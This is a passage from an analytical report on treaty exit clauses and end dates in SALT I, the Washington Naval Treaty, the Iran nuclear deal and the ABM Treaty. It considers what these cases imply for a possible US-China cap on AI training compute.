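Differences in which states can join each agreement may also distort the results. The network has about 211 states and 6,355 signatures in 2014, and its reported density of 4.9 percent comes from counting every state as a possible signer of every agreement, even though only three states could join the North American Agreement on Environmental Cooperation. The model controls for whether an agreement is open to all states, but that may not remove the distortion if small regional agreements tend to use short notice periods.

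Habit explains some of the pattern. A state's odds of signing an agreement with a particular notice period roughly double when it has signed four such agreements rather than one. Peacock and colleagues suggest that government advisers prefer familiar wording, partly because it confirms their earlier advice. They expect this preference to matter most for routine decisions, so it should matter less for a compute cap.

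States are also more likely to sign agreements that allow flexibility within their terms. Each extra point on a flexibility scale from 0 to 3 is associated with roughly double the odds of signature. The scale combines the right to opt out of particular terms, exceptions, and the ability to change the agreement later, so the result can't show whether a review clause alone would attract signatures.

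### Who asks for an exit right

The best evidence that vulnerable states want exit rights comes from international organisations. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, examined organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. They argue that a state that others can outvote needs protection against later changes and can demand an exit right as a condition of joining.

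One of their examples is the European Union's 2004 expansion. Ten countries were about to join 15 existing members that were richer and together had more votes, and the eastern candidates successfully demanded a right to leave. Developing countries similarly feared that weighted votes in the International Seabed Authority would favour rich countries, and they got majority voting and an exit clause.

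Being outvoted is a different danger from being held in second place. In a two-party compute treaty, China could veto any change, so it would not need an exit right to stop the United States from imposing new terms. It would need one if the original terms became more disadvantageous as its own potential grew. The voting rules in this study don't measure that danger or show whether a weak state expected to become stronger.

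Wu (2024) comes closer to measuring a rising party, using 473 treaties that protect foreign investors, covering 112 countries and 50 years. Wu argues that countries receiving investment gain bargaining power when investors compete to enter. A country whose international reputation has improved may then leave some treaties, or threaten to, to press for reform. Wu tests this by relating the end of treaties to improvements in the receiving country's position.

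Even so, this tests what countries do after they have risen, so it doesn't show that they signed because they expected to be able to leave. Investment treaties confusingly use "sunset clause" for a provision that protects existing investors for years after the treaty ends. Such a provision makes leaving less useful, so a researcher who treated it as an end date would get the effect backwards.

States do seem to learn from investment treaties. Peacock and colleagues cite findings by Yoram Haftel, Alexander Thompson and others that states that had faced arbitration claims from investors were more likely to end or renegotiate the terms behind those claims. This fits the idea that governments revise a bargain once they know its consequences. But the evidence concerns renegotiation after a bad experience, and Huikuri's interviews in Ecuador and Indonesia suggest that domestic politics can matter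 as much as the wish for a better deal.

### How often states leave and what it costs them

States rarely use their exit rights. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt calculates from UN records that states ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times from 1945 to 2010 and withdrew unilaterally only 572 times, or about once for every 130 ratifications.

The clauses may be useful even if few states leave. Daßler and colleagues point out that if the stronger members know a weak state can leave, they may treat it well enough that it never has to threaten to do so. But exits would also be rare if most treaties required little of their members, or if members would lose too much by leaving.

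Schmidt offers some evidence of how leaving a treaty affects a state's later agreements. He took 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty and compared how other states treated it before and after. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the state that left, relative to states outside the treaty. The drop was larger when the exit attracted more attention, and it extended to agreements on other subjects only when the state had left a security or economic treaty.

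A compute cap would probably count as a security treaty and its end would certainly attract attention, so the loss could be above average. But the estimate comes from treaties that continued without the leaver. If China left a treaty with only the United States, there would be no remaining members to offend, and the main harm to China would come from the American response. Counting ratifications also misses the most serious forms of retaliation, such as tighter export controls. The 7.9 percent figure is useful mainly as a sign that even lawful exit carries a penalty.

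### Treaties that nobody signed

All these samples include only treaties that exist, which makes it hard to tell whether end dates persuade trailing powers to sign. A sample could contain many unequal treaties with end dates because the end dates made trailing powers much more likely to sign, or only because negotiators proposed end dates often.

| | End date: proposed | End date: signed | No end date: proposed | No end date: signed |
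|---|---|---|---|---|
| End dates persuade | 50 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| End dates make no difference | 75 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

In both worlds, a researcher who looks only at signed treaties finds 40, of which 30 have an end date. The rejected proposals differ. In the first world, trailing powers accept 60 percent of the proposals with an end date and 20 percent of those without one. In the second, they accept 40 percent of each.

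Signatures can mislead too, because states do not always ratify what they sign. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) counts 33 states that have signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it. None of the parties to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ratified it, but only because its negotiators made it a political agreement to avoid a vote in the US Senate. Counting every unratified agreement as a rejection would misclassify that deal.

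The dataset in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* is a partial remedy. It covers arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never entered into force. A researcher could add the balance of power at the time of each proposal and what each government expected to happen to that balance, then check whether weaker states accepted proposals with end dates more often than those without. This would still miss treaties that negotiators never proposed because they expected the weaker side to refuse.

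## Have states accepted lower limits because the limits were temporary?

The record of a single negotiation can show why a government signed, which samples of treaties rarely do. In 1972 the United States accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union for five years, and Congress asked the president not to accept such limits again. That is good evidence that the end date mattered. The evidence is weaker for Japan, which accepted a smaller battle fleet in 1922, and mixed for Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

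### Fewer launchers for five years

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The first round produced two agreements, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles. It would last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner, and either side could leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972).

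Neither side could start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling, but only by scrapping the same number of older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, in service or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
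| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The ICBM figures come from the State Department's letter (1972) submitting the agreements to Nixon. Every extra submarine launcher had to replace an old launcher, so the totals could not rise, and the United States had to stay more than a quarter below the Soviet Union. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls the arrangement a "holding action" to give the two sides time to negotiate something more complete.

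These totals leave out bombers, where the United States was well ahead. Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* counts 457 American bombers and 157 Soviet ones at the end of 1972. Its combined totals for launchers and bombers are almost equal, at 2,167 for the United States and 2,207 for the Soviet Union.

The United States also had far more warheads, with 5,700 to the Soviet Union's 2,500 by the Pentagon's estimate for mid-1972. It had begun to fit its missiles with MIRVs, groups of warheads that can each hit a different target, and the agreement did not limit MIRVs. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the two countries had rough nuclear parity when they signed, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*.

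The United States was behind mainly in what the agreement counted. *SALT II*, an official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes the Soviet lead in launchers as compensation for the American lead in warheads and accuracy. The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said the deal only partly made up for the advantage the United States got from submarine bases abroad. He also claimed a right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies did so, but the United States rejected that claim.

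### Why five years was acceptable

American officials had to compare the unequal ceilings with what would happen without an agreement. Soviet ICBMs were increasing by about 200 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*, while the United States had not added to its missile launchers since 1967. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have had about 2,500 ICBM launchers by the end of 1977. According to a critique of SALT I in the archives of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), supporters used this comparison to argue that the agreement halted Soviet momentum, but the comparison ignores how much smaller the Soviet force had been when the talks began.

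The comparison may also have overstated how quickly the Soviet Union was still adding launchers. Norris and colleagues later counted 308 new Soviet ICBM launchers in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972. If the Soviet programme was already nearing its end, the United States gained less from the freeze than its supporters believed.

But the freeze also restricted the United States very little at first, because it had no new launchers ready to deploy. Its next missile submarine, the Trident, was due after 1979. This resembles the early years of the worked example, when the cap restricts the weaker state little. If the freeze had lasted into the 1980s, the United States would have had to scrap an older launcher for every one it added at sea, and could have had no more than 710 at sea.

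The American lead in MIRVs was temporary too. The reference article *SALT Treaties* says the United States developed them five years ahead of the Soviet Union. Soviet missiles were generally larger and could carry more weight, so the Soviet lead in launchers would matter more once those missiles also had MIRVs. Norris and colleagues' figures show Soviet ICBMs starting to carry more than one separately aimed warhead in 1975. The five-year term therefore ended the inequality at about the time the United States was losing the MIRV lead that made up for it. The timing may have been a coincidence, but a state whose advantage is shrinking has a reason to want an end date, just as a rising state does.

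The best evidence that the end date mattered comes from Congress. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured high defence spending, proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones (NTI, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*). The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). When Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September, he welcomed the support of both parties (Nixon, 1972, *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*).

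Congress approved unequal limits that would last five years and asked for equal ones afterwards. *The Aftermath of SALT*, a magazine commentary, judged that enough senators opposed a permanent agreement on the same terms to block it.

Other factors besides the end date helped the Interim Agreement win support. Nixon submitted it for approval by a simple majority in each house of Congress, whereas a permanent treaty would have needed two thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs supported the talks on the condition that research and development on new weapons continued. In the programme *The United States and SALT* (1979), an opponent of the next agreement complained that the government had since cancelled, delayed or stretched out every weapons programme it had promised in order to get SALT I. Some of the support in 1972 evidently depended on those promises as well as on the agreement's short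 duration.

The United States also tried to make sure that a fuller agreement would follow. On 9 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, said that if the two sides had not agreed on more complete limits on offensive arms within five years, "U.S. supreme interests could be jeopardized". That would be a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, whose extraordinary-events clause used similar words. The five-year deadline matched the term of the Interim Agreement on offensive arms. The two sides had still not reached a fuller agreement five years later, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002.

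### Kissinger's objection to short terms

Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the 1972 agreements as national security adviser, later gave reasons both for and against a short term. In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a ten-year successor. Just afterward, Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, told reporters that the two sides might accept an inequality for five years but would find ten much harder (White House, *Press Conference of Henry A. Kissinger*, 1974). He said the Interim Agreement had frozen an existing gap in launchers for five years, and that another ten years of it would have been unacceptable.

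Kissinger objected that during a short agreement, each side spends the whole term preparing for the "break-out period", when the limits no longer apply. In the summer of 1974 the two governments had discussed extending the Interim Agreement by two or three years. The Soviet Union would have kept more launchers, and the United States would have had more missiles with MIRVs. The negotiators struggled to decide how many extra warheads were worth one extra launcher. The extension would also have expired around 1979, just as the Trident, the American B-1 bomber and the main Soviet MIRV programme were reaching deployment and each government most feared the other's new weapons.

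They chose equal numbers for ten years instead. A deployment cycle usually took about five years, so the new agreement would cover two.

Kissinger had reasons to stress the faults of a short term, because he was defending a deal he had just negotiated and equal numbers also addressed Jackson's complaint. But his argument does not depend on his motives. If a weapon takes five years to build, a government that starts when it signs a five-year agreement will have the weapon ready when the agreement ends.

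### What the two sides built

Both sides added thousands of warheads after signing. These are the Pentagon's estimates, as Norris and colleagues reproduce them:

| Date | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| 30 September 1977 | 8,400 | 3,300 | 5,100 |
| 1 January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 | 4,200 |
| 1 January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

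Over the agreement's five years, the American total rose by 47 percent and the Soviet total by 32 percent. Norris and colleagues' own counts are higher, partly because they include more bomber weapons. Between the end of 1972 and the end of 1977, those counts rose from 7,601 to 10,580 for the United States and from 2,573 to 4,242 for the Soviet Union. By either count, the United States, which had the lower launcher ceiling, increased its lead in warheads while the ceiling was in force.

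Between 1972 and 1977, the United States increased the number of warheads on its missiles from 4,028 to 6,976 without adding any launchers. It had 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers in both years.

The approaching end date doesn't explain this growth. The first American ICBMs with MIRVs, the Minuteman IIIs, went on alert in August 1970, nearly two years before the agreement. The State Department told Nixon in its letter that the United States could keep converting its launchers for the Minuteman III and for Poseidon, a submarine missile with MIRVs. Soviet modernisation also started early. In October 1972, the month the agreement entered into force, a CIA official told colleagues that the agency had confirmed the existence of a large new Soviet missile. The agreement allowed both governments' programmes, and a permanent agreement with the same terms would have allowed them too.

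The Pentagon history argues that SALT made the arms race worse because it limited launchers but not MIRVs or modernisation. A government that cannot add launchers has more reason to put extra warheads on each one. But the American MIRV programme was well under way by 1972, so much of the increase in warheads would probably have happened anyway.

Soviet warheads increased fastest after the agreement's planned end, more than doubling between September 1977 and January 1981. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers did not rise, so this does not appear to be the break-out that Kissinger feared. By Norris and colleagues' count, the Soviet Union had 1,433 launchers at the end of 1977 and 1,398 at the end of 1981, while the warheads on them rose from 2,363 to 5,302. Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), attributes the increase to MIRVs, which SALT I did not limit.

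### After the end date

The Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977, and its successor was not ready. On 23 September the United States announced that it would keep to the limits while negotiations continued if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement two days later, and the end date passed without a race to build launchers.

That is only weak evidence that end dates are safe. Neither government seems to have wanted many more launchers in 1977, since both could add warheads to the launchers they had. They were also still negotiating and had reason to protect the talks. A state that had spent five years preparing to exceed the limits might have behaved differently.

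President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, and it was to last until the end of 1985. It limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 during 1981. At most 1,320 could have multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Norris and colleagues count 2,548 Soviet launchers and bombers at the end of 1979, so the Soviet Union would have had to retire about 300 to meet the lower limit. They count 2,086 American ones, but this leaves out several hundred stored bombers that the treaty would have counted.

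On paper, the United States had received the equality that Jackson demanded. James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, had already argued that equal numbers of launchers would not be enough, because Soviet missiles could carry much more weight. Opponents in *The United States and SALT* said that SALT II "only appears to be equal" and did not meet Jackson's standard. A state that accepts a lower limit now in return for equality later still has to negotiate what "equality" means.

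In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the vote never took place. Each government nevertheless said it would observe the treaty as long as the other did, and the United States did not repudiate it until 1986. So for most of the nine years after October 1977, both said they were observing limits that no treaty in force required. The formal end date influenced them less than their interest in restraining each other.

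### Japan's smaller battle fleet

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, Japan accepted a limit of 315,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, while the United States and Britain could each have 525,000. This was 60 percent of either rival's limit, but Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 percent.

Under Article XXIII, any of the five parties could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, but the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. Japan could therefore be sure of being able to end the ratio, but only after about 14 years.

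There is little evidence that this persuaded Japan to sign. Its navy minister and chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, believed that Japan could not win a building race against the United States. In a message from Washington in December 1921, he argued that Japan could not fight the Americans without borrowing abroad, and that only the Americans could lend enough. The navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget. Japan also made immediate gains, as the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific possessions, and Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted it to scrap.

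If Katō was right about the arms race, Japan would have fallen below 60 percent without a treaty, so a longer treaty would have protected it for longer. The end date was valuable only if Japan could expect to do better than he thought. Officers who opposed the ratio gained influence over naval policy in the early 1930s, and Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty at the earliest possible date.

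The date did affect when navies prepared their next battleships. The Washington Treaty had stopped most battleship construction, and a 1930 treaty extended the pause until the end of 1936. Japan's naval staff requested designs for the *Yamato* class in October 1934, two months before the government gave notice, and the designers produced a first version in March 1935. This design work was lawful because the treaty limited only ships. The navy began building *Yamato* in November 1937. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, while the Washington limits were 35,000 tons and 16 inches.

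Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the pause in battleship building, so it must have done most of the design work beforehand too. But it designed them to stay within the 35,000-ton limit that it, France and the United States had kept in a new treaty in 1936. Britain wanted to replace old ships as soon as it could, whereas Japan wanted individually superior ships because it expected to have fewer.

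The end date did not create either aim, but because of it both navies knew when they could start building and were able to have designs ready in time. If the treaty had instead allowed exit at any time on short notice, they would have had a less definite date to plan for, but Japan could have started sooner.

### Iran's expiring limits

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted tighter limits than other countries without nuclear weapons, in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. They promised to treat Iran's nuclear programme like that of any other country without nuclear weapons once Iran had carried out the deal successfully. The restrictions ended in stages.

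| Restriction | Length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| UN limits on arms sales | 5 years | October 2020 |
| UN limits on ballistic missile activity | 8 years | October 2023 |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent, and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
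| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a reactor or, at about 90 percent, a bomb. Iran's pledge not to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

The length of the limits mattered to Iran. In June 2015 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly rejected restrictions lasting 10 or 12 years. Three weeks later his negotiators accepted some lasting 15 years. The end dates probably made the deal easier to accept, but Iran is very unlikely to have gone beyond its leader's stated limit without sanctions relief.

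Critics argued that Iran could wait out the restrictions. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned the US Congress in March 2015 that the main ones would expire in about a decade, leaving Iran free to build a large enrichment industry without breaking any promise. President Barack Obama accepted part of this argument, saying in an April interview that by years 13 to 15, Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb.

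Obama replied that the deal gained time. The US government estimated that before the deal Iran needed two to three months to produce enough material for one bomb, and that under the deal's limits it would need about a year. Obama argued that a later president would have the same options for stopping Iran as he did, and would know more about the programme because of the inspections.

Both sides of this argument expected Iran's capacity to grow when the limits ended, but they disagreed about what would have happened without the agreement. A temporary agreement was a poor choice if more pressure could have produced a permanent one. But if Iran would otherwise have gone on expanding its capacity in 2015, a delay of ten or more years was worth having even if nothing replaced the limits afterwards.

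The deal did not last long enough to settle the question. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, calling the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable". None of the limits on enrichment had expired, and international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to them.

Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them in steps. It passed the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, then reached 20 percent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. By mid-June 2025, inspectors estimated that it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

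This growth followed the American exit and had little to do with an approaching end date. The stockpile and enrichment limits still had more than eleven years to run when Iran broke them. Iran described its steps as a response to the loss of sanctions relief, and the timing is consistent with that. Domestic politics and Israeli sabotage also influenced some of the steps, such as the move to 60 percent enrichment, which came days after an attack on the enrichment plant at Natanz.

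The end dates did affect what Iran planned to do later. Under a long-term plan that leaked in 2016, Iran would install thousands of more powerful centrifuges from January 2027, a year after the cap on centrifuges was due to end. The deal let Iran test small numbers of these machines in the meantime, so it could lawfully do part of the preparation while the limits applied. Netanyahu had predicted this growth, but it remained a plan. Because the United States left the deal, it is impossible to know whether Iran would have carried out the plan on schedule or accepted longer limits in return for something else.

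In 2025, an approaching end date did make the states enforcing the Iran nuclear deal hurry. A UN Security Council resolution let any party to the deal restore earlier UN sanctions, with no risk of a veto, if Iran seriously failed to comply. This power was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day process on 28 August and treated the sanctions as back in force from late September, although Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. The European governments were also worried about Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. But after 18 October they would have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

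## Who gained from the right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty?

The United States gained the most, although it was the stronger party. The 1972 ABM Treaty let either side leave on six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002 to build defences against long-range missiles. Russia, the weaker party, wanted to keep the treaty because it limited a technology in which the United States was ahead. The exit clause therefore did little to reassure Russia.

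### What the treaty limited

The treaty stopped both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. The 1972 text (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

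The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota, but its site there operated only from October 1975 to February 1976, according to *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming* (Dodge, 2020).

Missile defences can threaten a rival because, if a first strike destroyed most of the rival's nuclear weapons, even a modest defence could stop many of the missiles that survived. Suppose that a first strike destroys 90 percent of a country's warheads, and that the attacker has 250 interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead. These percentages are invented.

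| Warheads before the attack | Warheads that survive | Stopped by the defence, on average | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 600 | 125 | 475 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 100 | 50 |

The same defence stops about a fifth of the larger retaliation and two thirds of the smaller one, partly because the attacker can fire two interceptors at many of the warheads in the smaller one. Fifty warheads would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, so the weaker country would mainly worry that the defence might grow.

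By 2001, Russia's arsenal was likely to fall below 1,500 warheads within a decade as old weapons wore out and money ran short, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*. Russian analysts worried that a few hundred interceptors might then be enough to stop a retaliatory strike. They also expected the United States to be able to add interceptors quickly once it had the radars and satellites to guide them.

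The Soviet Union had benefited from the treaty too. Dodge cites an analyst's view that the treaty spared the Soviet Union an expensive competition in a field where the United States had better technology, leaving it more money for other weapons.

Russia in 2001 did not fully fit the description of a temporarily inferior party, because its nuclear forces were shrinking and it had little prospect of catching up soon. The case is therefore better evidence about what an exit clause does for a weak state than about what it does for a rising one.

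### Who decides whether events are extraordinary

Article XV gave the treaty "unlimited duration", but let a party leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The party had to give six months' notice and state what the events were.

The clause let the party that wanted to withdraw decide whether the test for withdrawal was met. In December 2001, Senator Joseph Biden doubted that the threats cited by President George W. Bush's administration met that test. But Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that he was not sure winning the legal argument would stop the president.

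American law did not stop Bush either. The treaty had needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate, but Bush withdrew from it without a vote in Congress. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued to block the withdrawal, and a federal court dismissed their case in December 2002.

### Two failed attempts to change the treaty

Before Bush sought to end the treaty, President Bill Clinton asked Russia to amend it so that the United States could put 100 interceptors in Alaska to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Clinton's government offered to keep most of the treaty's other limits, but said it would later ask for more interceptors and for sensors in space. Russian officials suspected that a series of small changes would eventually allow a large defence, and refused.

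The Congressional Research Service says Russia apparently never believed Clinton would withdraw from the treaty, which may have made refusing to amend it seem safe. In September 2000, Clinton left the decision on deploying a national missile defense to the next president, after interceptors had missed their targets in two of three tests.

Bush took office in January 2001 and did not want an amended treaty. His government proposed that the two countries withdraw together, but Russia refused. By September the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, was willing to accept changes that kept the ban on a national missile defence. Kile reports in *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* that the talks then broke down over testing. Russia wanted to discuss each part of the American test programme in detail, and the Bush administration feared that this would amount to a Russian veto.

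Russia became more flexible once US withdrawal looked likely, and the Congressional Research Service judges that Clinton would have found its new position acceptable. This shift fits Helfer's argument that a right to leave gives a state more influence. But by then the United States preferred no treaty to an amended one, so Russia had nothing to gain by making concessions.

The treaty restrained the United States while it lasted. In October 2001 the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, postponed three missile-tracking tests that would have violated it.

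### Notice, and a quiet response

Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. In the diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited states and other groups that had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states developing long-range missiles to deliver them. It added that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia had become cooperative. Bush argued that the attacks of 11 September showed that terrorists and hostile smaller states were now the greatest danger to the United States and Russia.

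President Vladimir Putin told the Financial Times that neither terrorists nor rogue states had long-range missiles or were ever likely to get them. North Korea has since built some, so the American forecast was more accurate on this point. That does not settle whether the United States had to leave the treaty to defend itself.

Putin called the withdrawal "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia, which already had ways to get its missiles through a defence. The US and Russian governments had worked together on their public statements beforehand. Russia had earlier warned that a unilateral withdrawal could bring down more than 30 other agreements, but it did not pull out of any of them at the time.

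Kile gives several reasons for Russia's restraint. Putin wanted better relations with the United States to help the Russian economy, and the two countries were cooperating in Afghanistan. Russia could do little to stop the American programme. Its nuclear forces were about to shrink for lack of money, so it badly wanted a treaty that would bring American forces down to the same level.

Russia also had time to respond. Igor Sergeyev, a former defence minister who advised Putin, said the withdrawal would cause no problems for Russia's military security for 10 to 15 years. Ivanov called the American defences "virtual" in June 2002 (Boese 2002, *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*).

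### Easier exit in the Moscow Treaty

Russia got its treaty during the notice period. Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, known as the Moscow Treaty, on 24 May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. Each country had to cut its deployed long-range nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, nearly two thirds below the level then. The Moscow Treaty's exit terms were much looser than those of the ABM Treaty.

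| | ABM Treaty | Moscow Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| End date | None | 31 December 2012, unless extended or replaced |
| Notice before leaving | Six months | Three months |
| Reasons required | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests | None |

Each side had to reach the Moscow Treaty's new warhead limit by 31 December 2012, the same day the treaty would expire unless the parties extended it. Until then, each could keep as many warheads as the 1991 START treaty allowed. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in 2011.

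Putin had asked for irreversible, verifiable cuts and had proposed a range that went down to 1,500 warheads. The Moscow Treaty did not require either side to destroy warheads, and the United States planned to store some of those it removed. The treaty also relied entirely on START's inspection system, which was due to end in 2009.

The right to withdraw on three months' notice is worth more to a country that has spare warheads and enough missiles to carry them. Russia had the same right but less money to rebuild with. It still gained a formal treaty on the cuts, which the United States had been reluctant to give. Russian officials counted this as a diplomatic success, even though either side could leave so easily.

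### Russia's link to START II

The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it no longer felt bound by START II, a treaty on offensive weapons that it had signed with the United States in 1993. START II would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead.

Russia had prepared this response two years earlier. Its START II ratification law, translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, listed US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event entitling Russia to leave START II. The law also kept START II from taking effect until the United States approved a set of 1997 agreements, some of which clarified the ABM Treaty. The United States never approved them all, so START II never took effect.

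Russia's declaration in June 2002 therefore changed little. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty must not undermine the treaty's purpose before it takes effect, and Russia freed itself only from this duty. Its response was lawful, and it had announced the condition in advance.

Russia's linking of START II to the ABM Treaty failed to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty because the United States no longer cared much about START II. A State Department spokesman described President George W. Bush as "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads (Boese 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). President George H. W. Bush had called missiles with multiple warheads the most destabilizing strategic weapons, so the threat to abandon START II might have worked better ten years earlier.

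Russia's shortage of money also weakened the threat. Russia was building fewer than ten of its newest land-based missiles a year. The Congressional Research Service estimated that even if each of these missiles carried three warheads, Russia's land-based force would probably have fewer than 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, down from more than 3,500.

Russia also wanted reductions for its own benefit. When the Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, Putin (2000), in *Statement of the Acting President of the Russian Federation, Vladimir V. Putin*, said that it would give Russia parity with the United States at lower cost, and offered to go down to 1,500 warheads. Ending the reductions would therefore have hurt Russia. START II had one serious drawback for Russia, which relied heavily on land-based missiles with multiple warheads and would have had to replace many of them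 with expensive new missiles. Dropping the treaty let Russia keep some of the old missiles for longer, which saved money but put little pressure on the United States.

### When an exit clause reassures the weaker side

An exit clause is more valuable to the side that the treaty holds back more. In the worked example of a compute cap, the cap holds the trailing power back more each year, so the right to leave is valuable to it. The ABM Treaty mostly held back the United States, which had the money and technology to build a larger defence. For Russia, the exit clause mainly created a risk that the limit on its rival would disappear.

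The treaty stopped binding both countries on the same day, but the United States was better able to take advantage of this. On 15 June 2002, two days after the treaty ended, American officials broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska. Preparatory work there had begun the year before, and the treaty would have allowed the site if it was strictly for testing. Six months' notice gave Russia enough time to negotiate the Moscow Treaty but far too little to develop new weapons.

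An equal ceiling on AI training runs could put China in Russia's position because, like the ABM Treaty, it would mostly restrict the stronger side. An easy right to withdraw might then worry China more than reassure it.

### What the United States did with its freedom

According to the head of its missile defence programme, the Pentagon gained from the withdrawal because it could test more kinds of sensor (such as radars on ships), work with other countries on defences, and deploy systems when they were ready.

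The withdrawal produced modest results for a long time. By 2021 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its territory, and they had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests. The Carnegie Endowment's *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2021) argues that the United States could have had a similar defence without leaving the treaty, because it allowed 100 interceptors in North Dakota.

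That argument holds for the number of interceptors but is weaker on their purpose. Article I banned any system meant to defend the whole country, and the treaty allowed the North Dakota site to protect missile silos. Russia could have objected if the United States had used that site as a national defence against North Korea. The treaty also banned the ship-based defences the Pentagon wanted to develop. Leaving gave the United States legal freedom, but it is less clear that it made the country much safer.

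### Did the withdrawal start an arms race?

Dodge argues that US withdrawal neither set off an arms race nor prevented further agreements, contrary to critics' predictions. Russia signed the Moscow Treaty within six months of the notice. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz made the same case the day after the ABM Treaty ended, in an article reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002).

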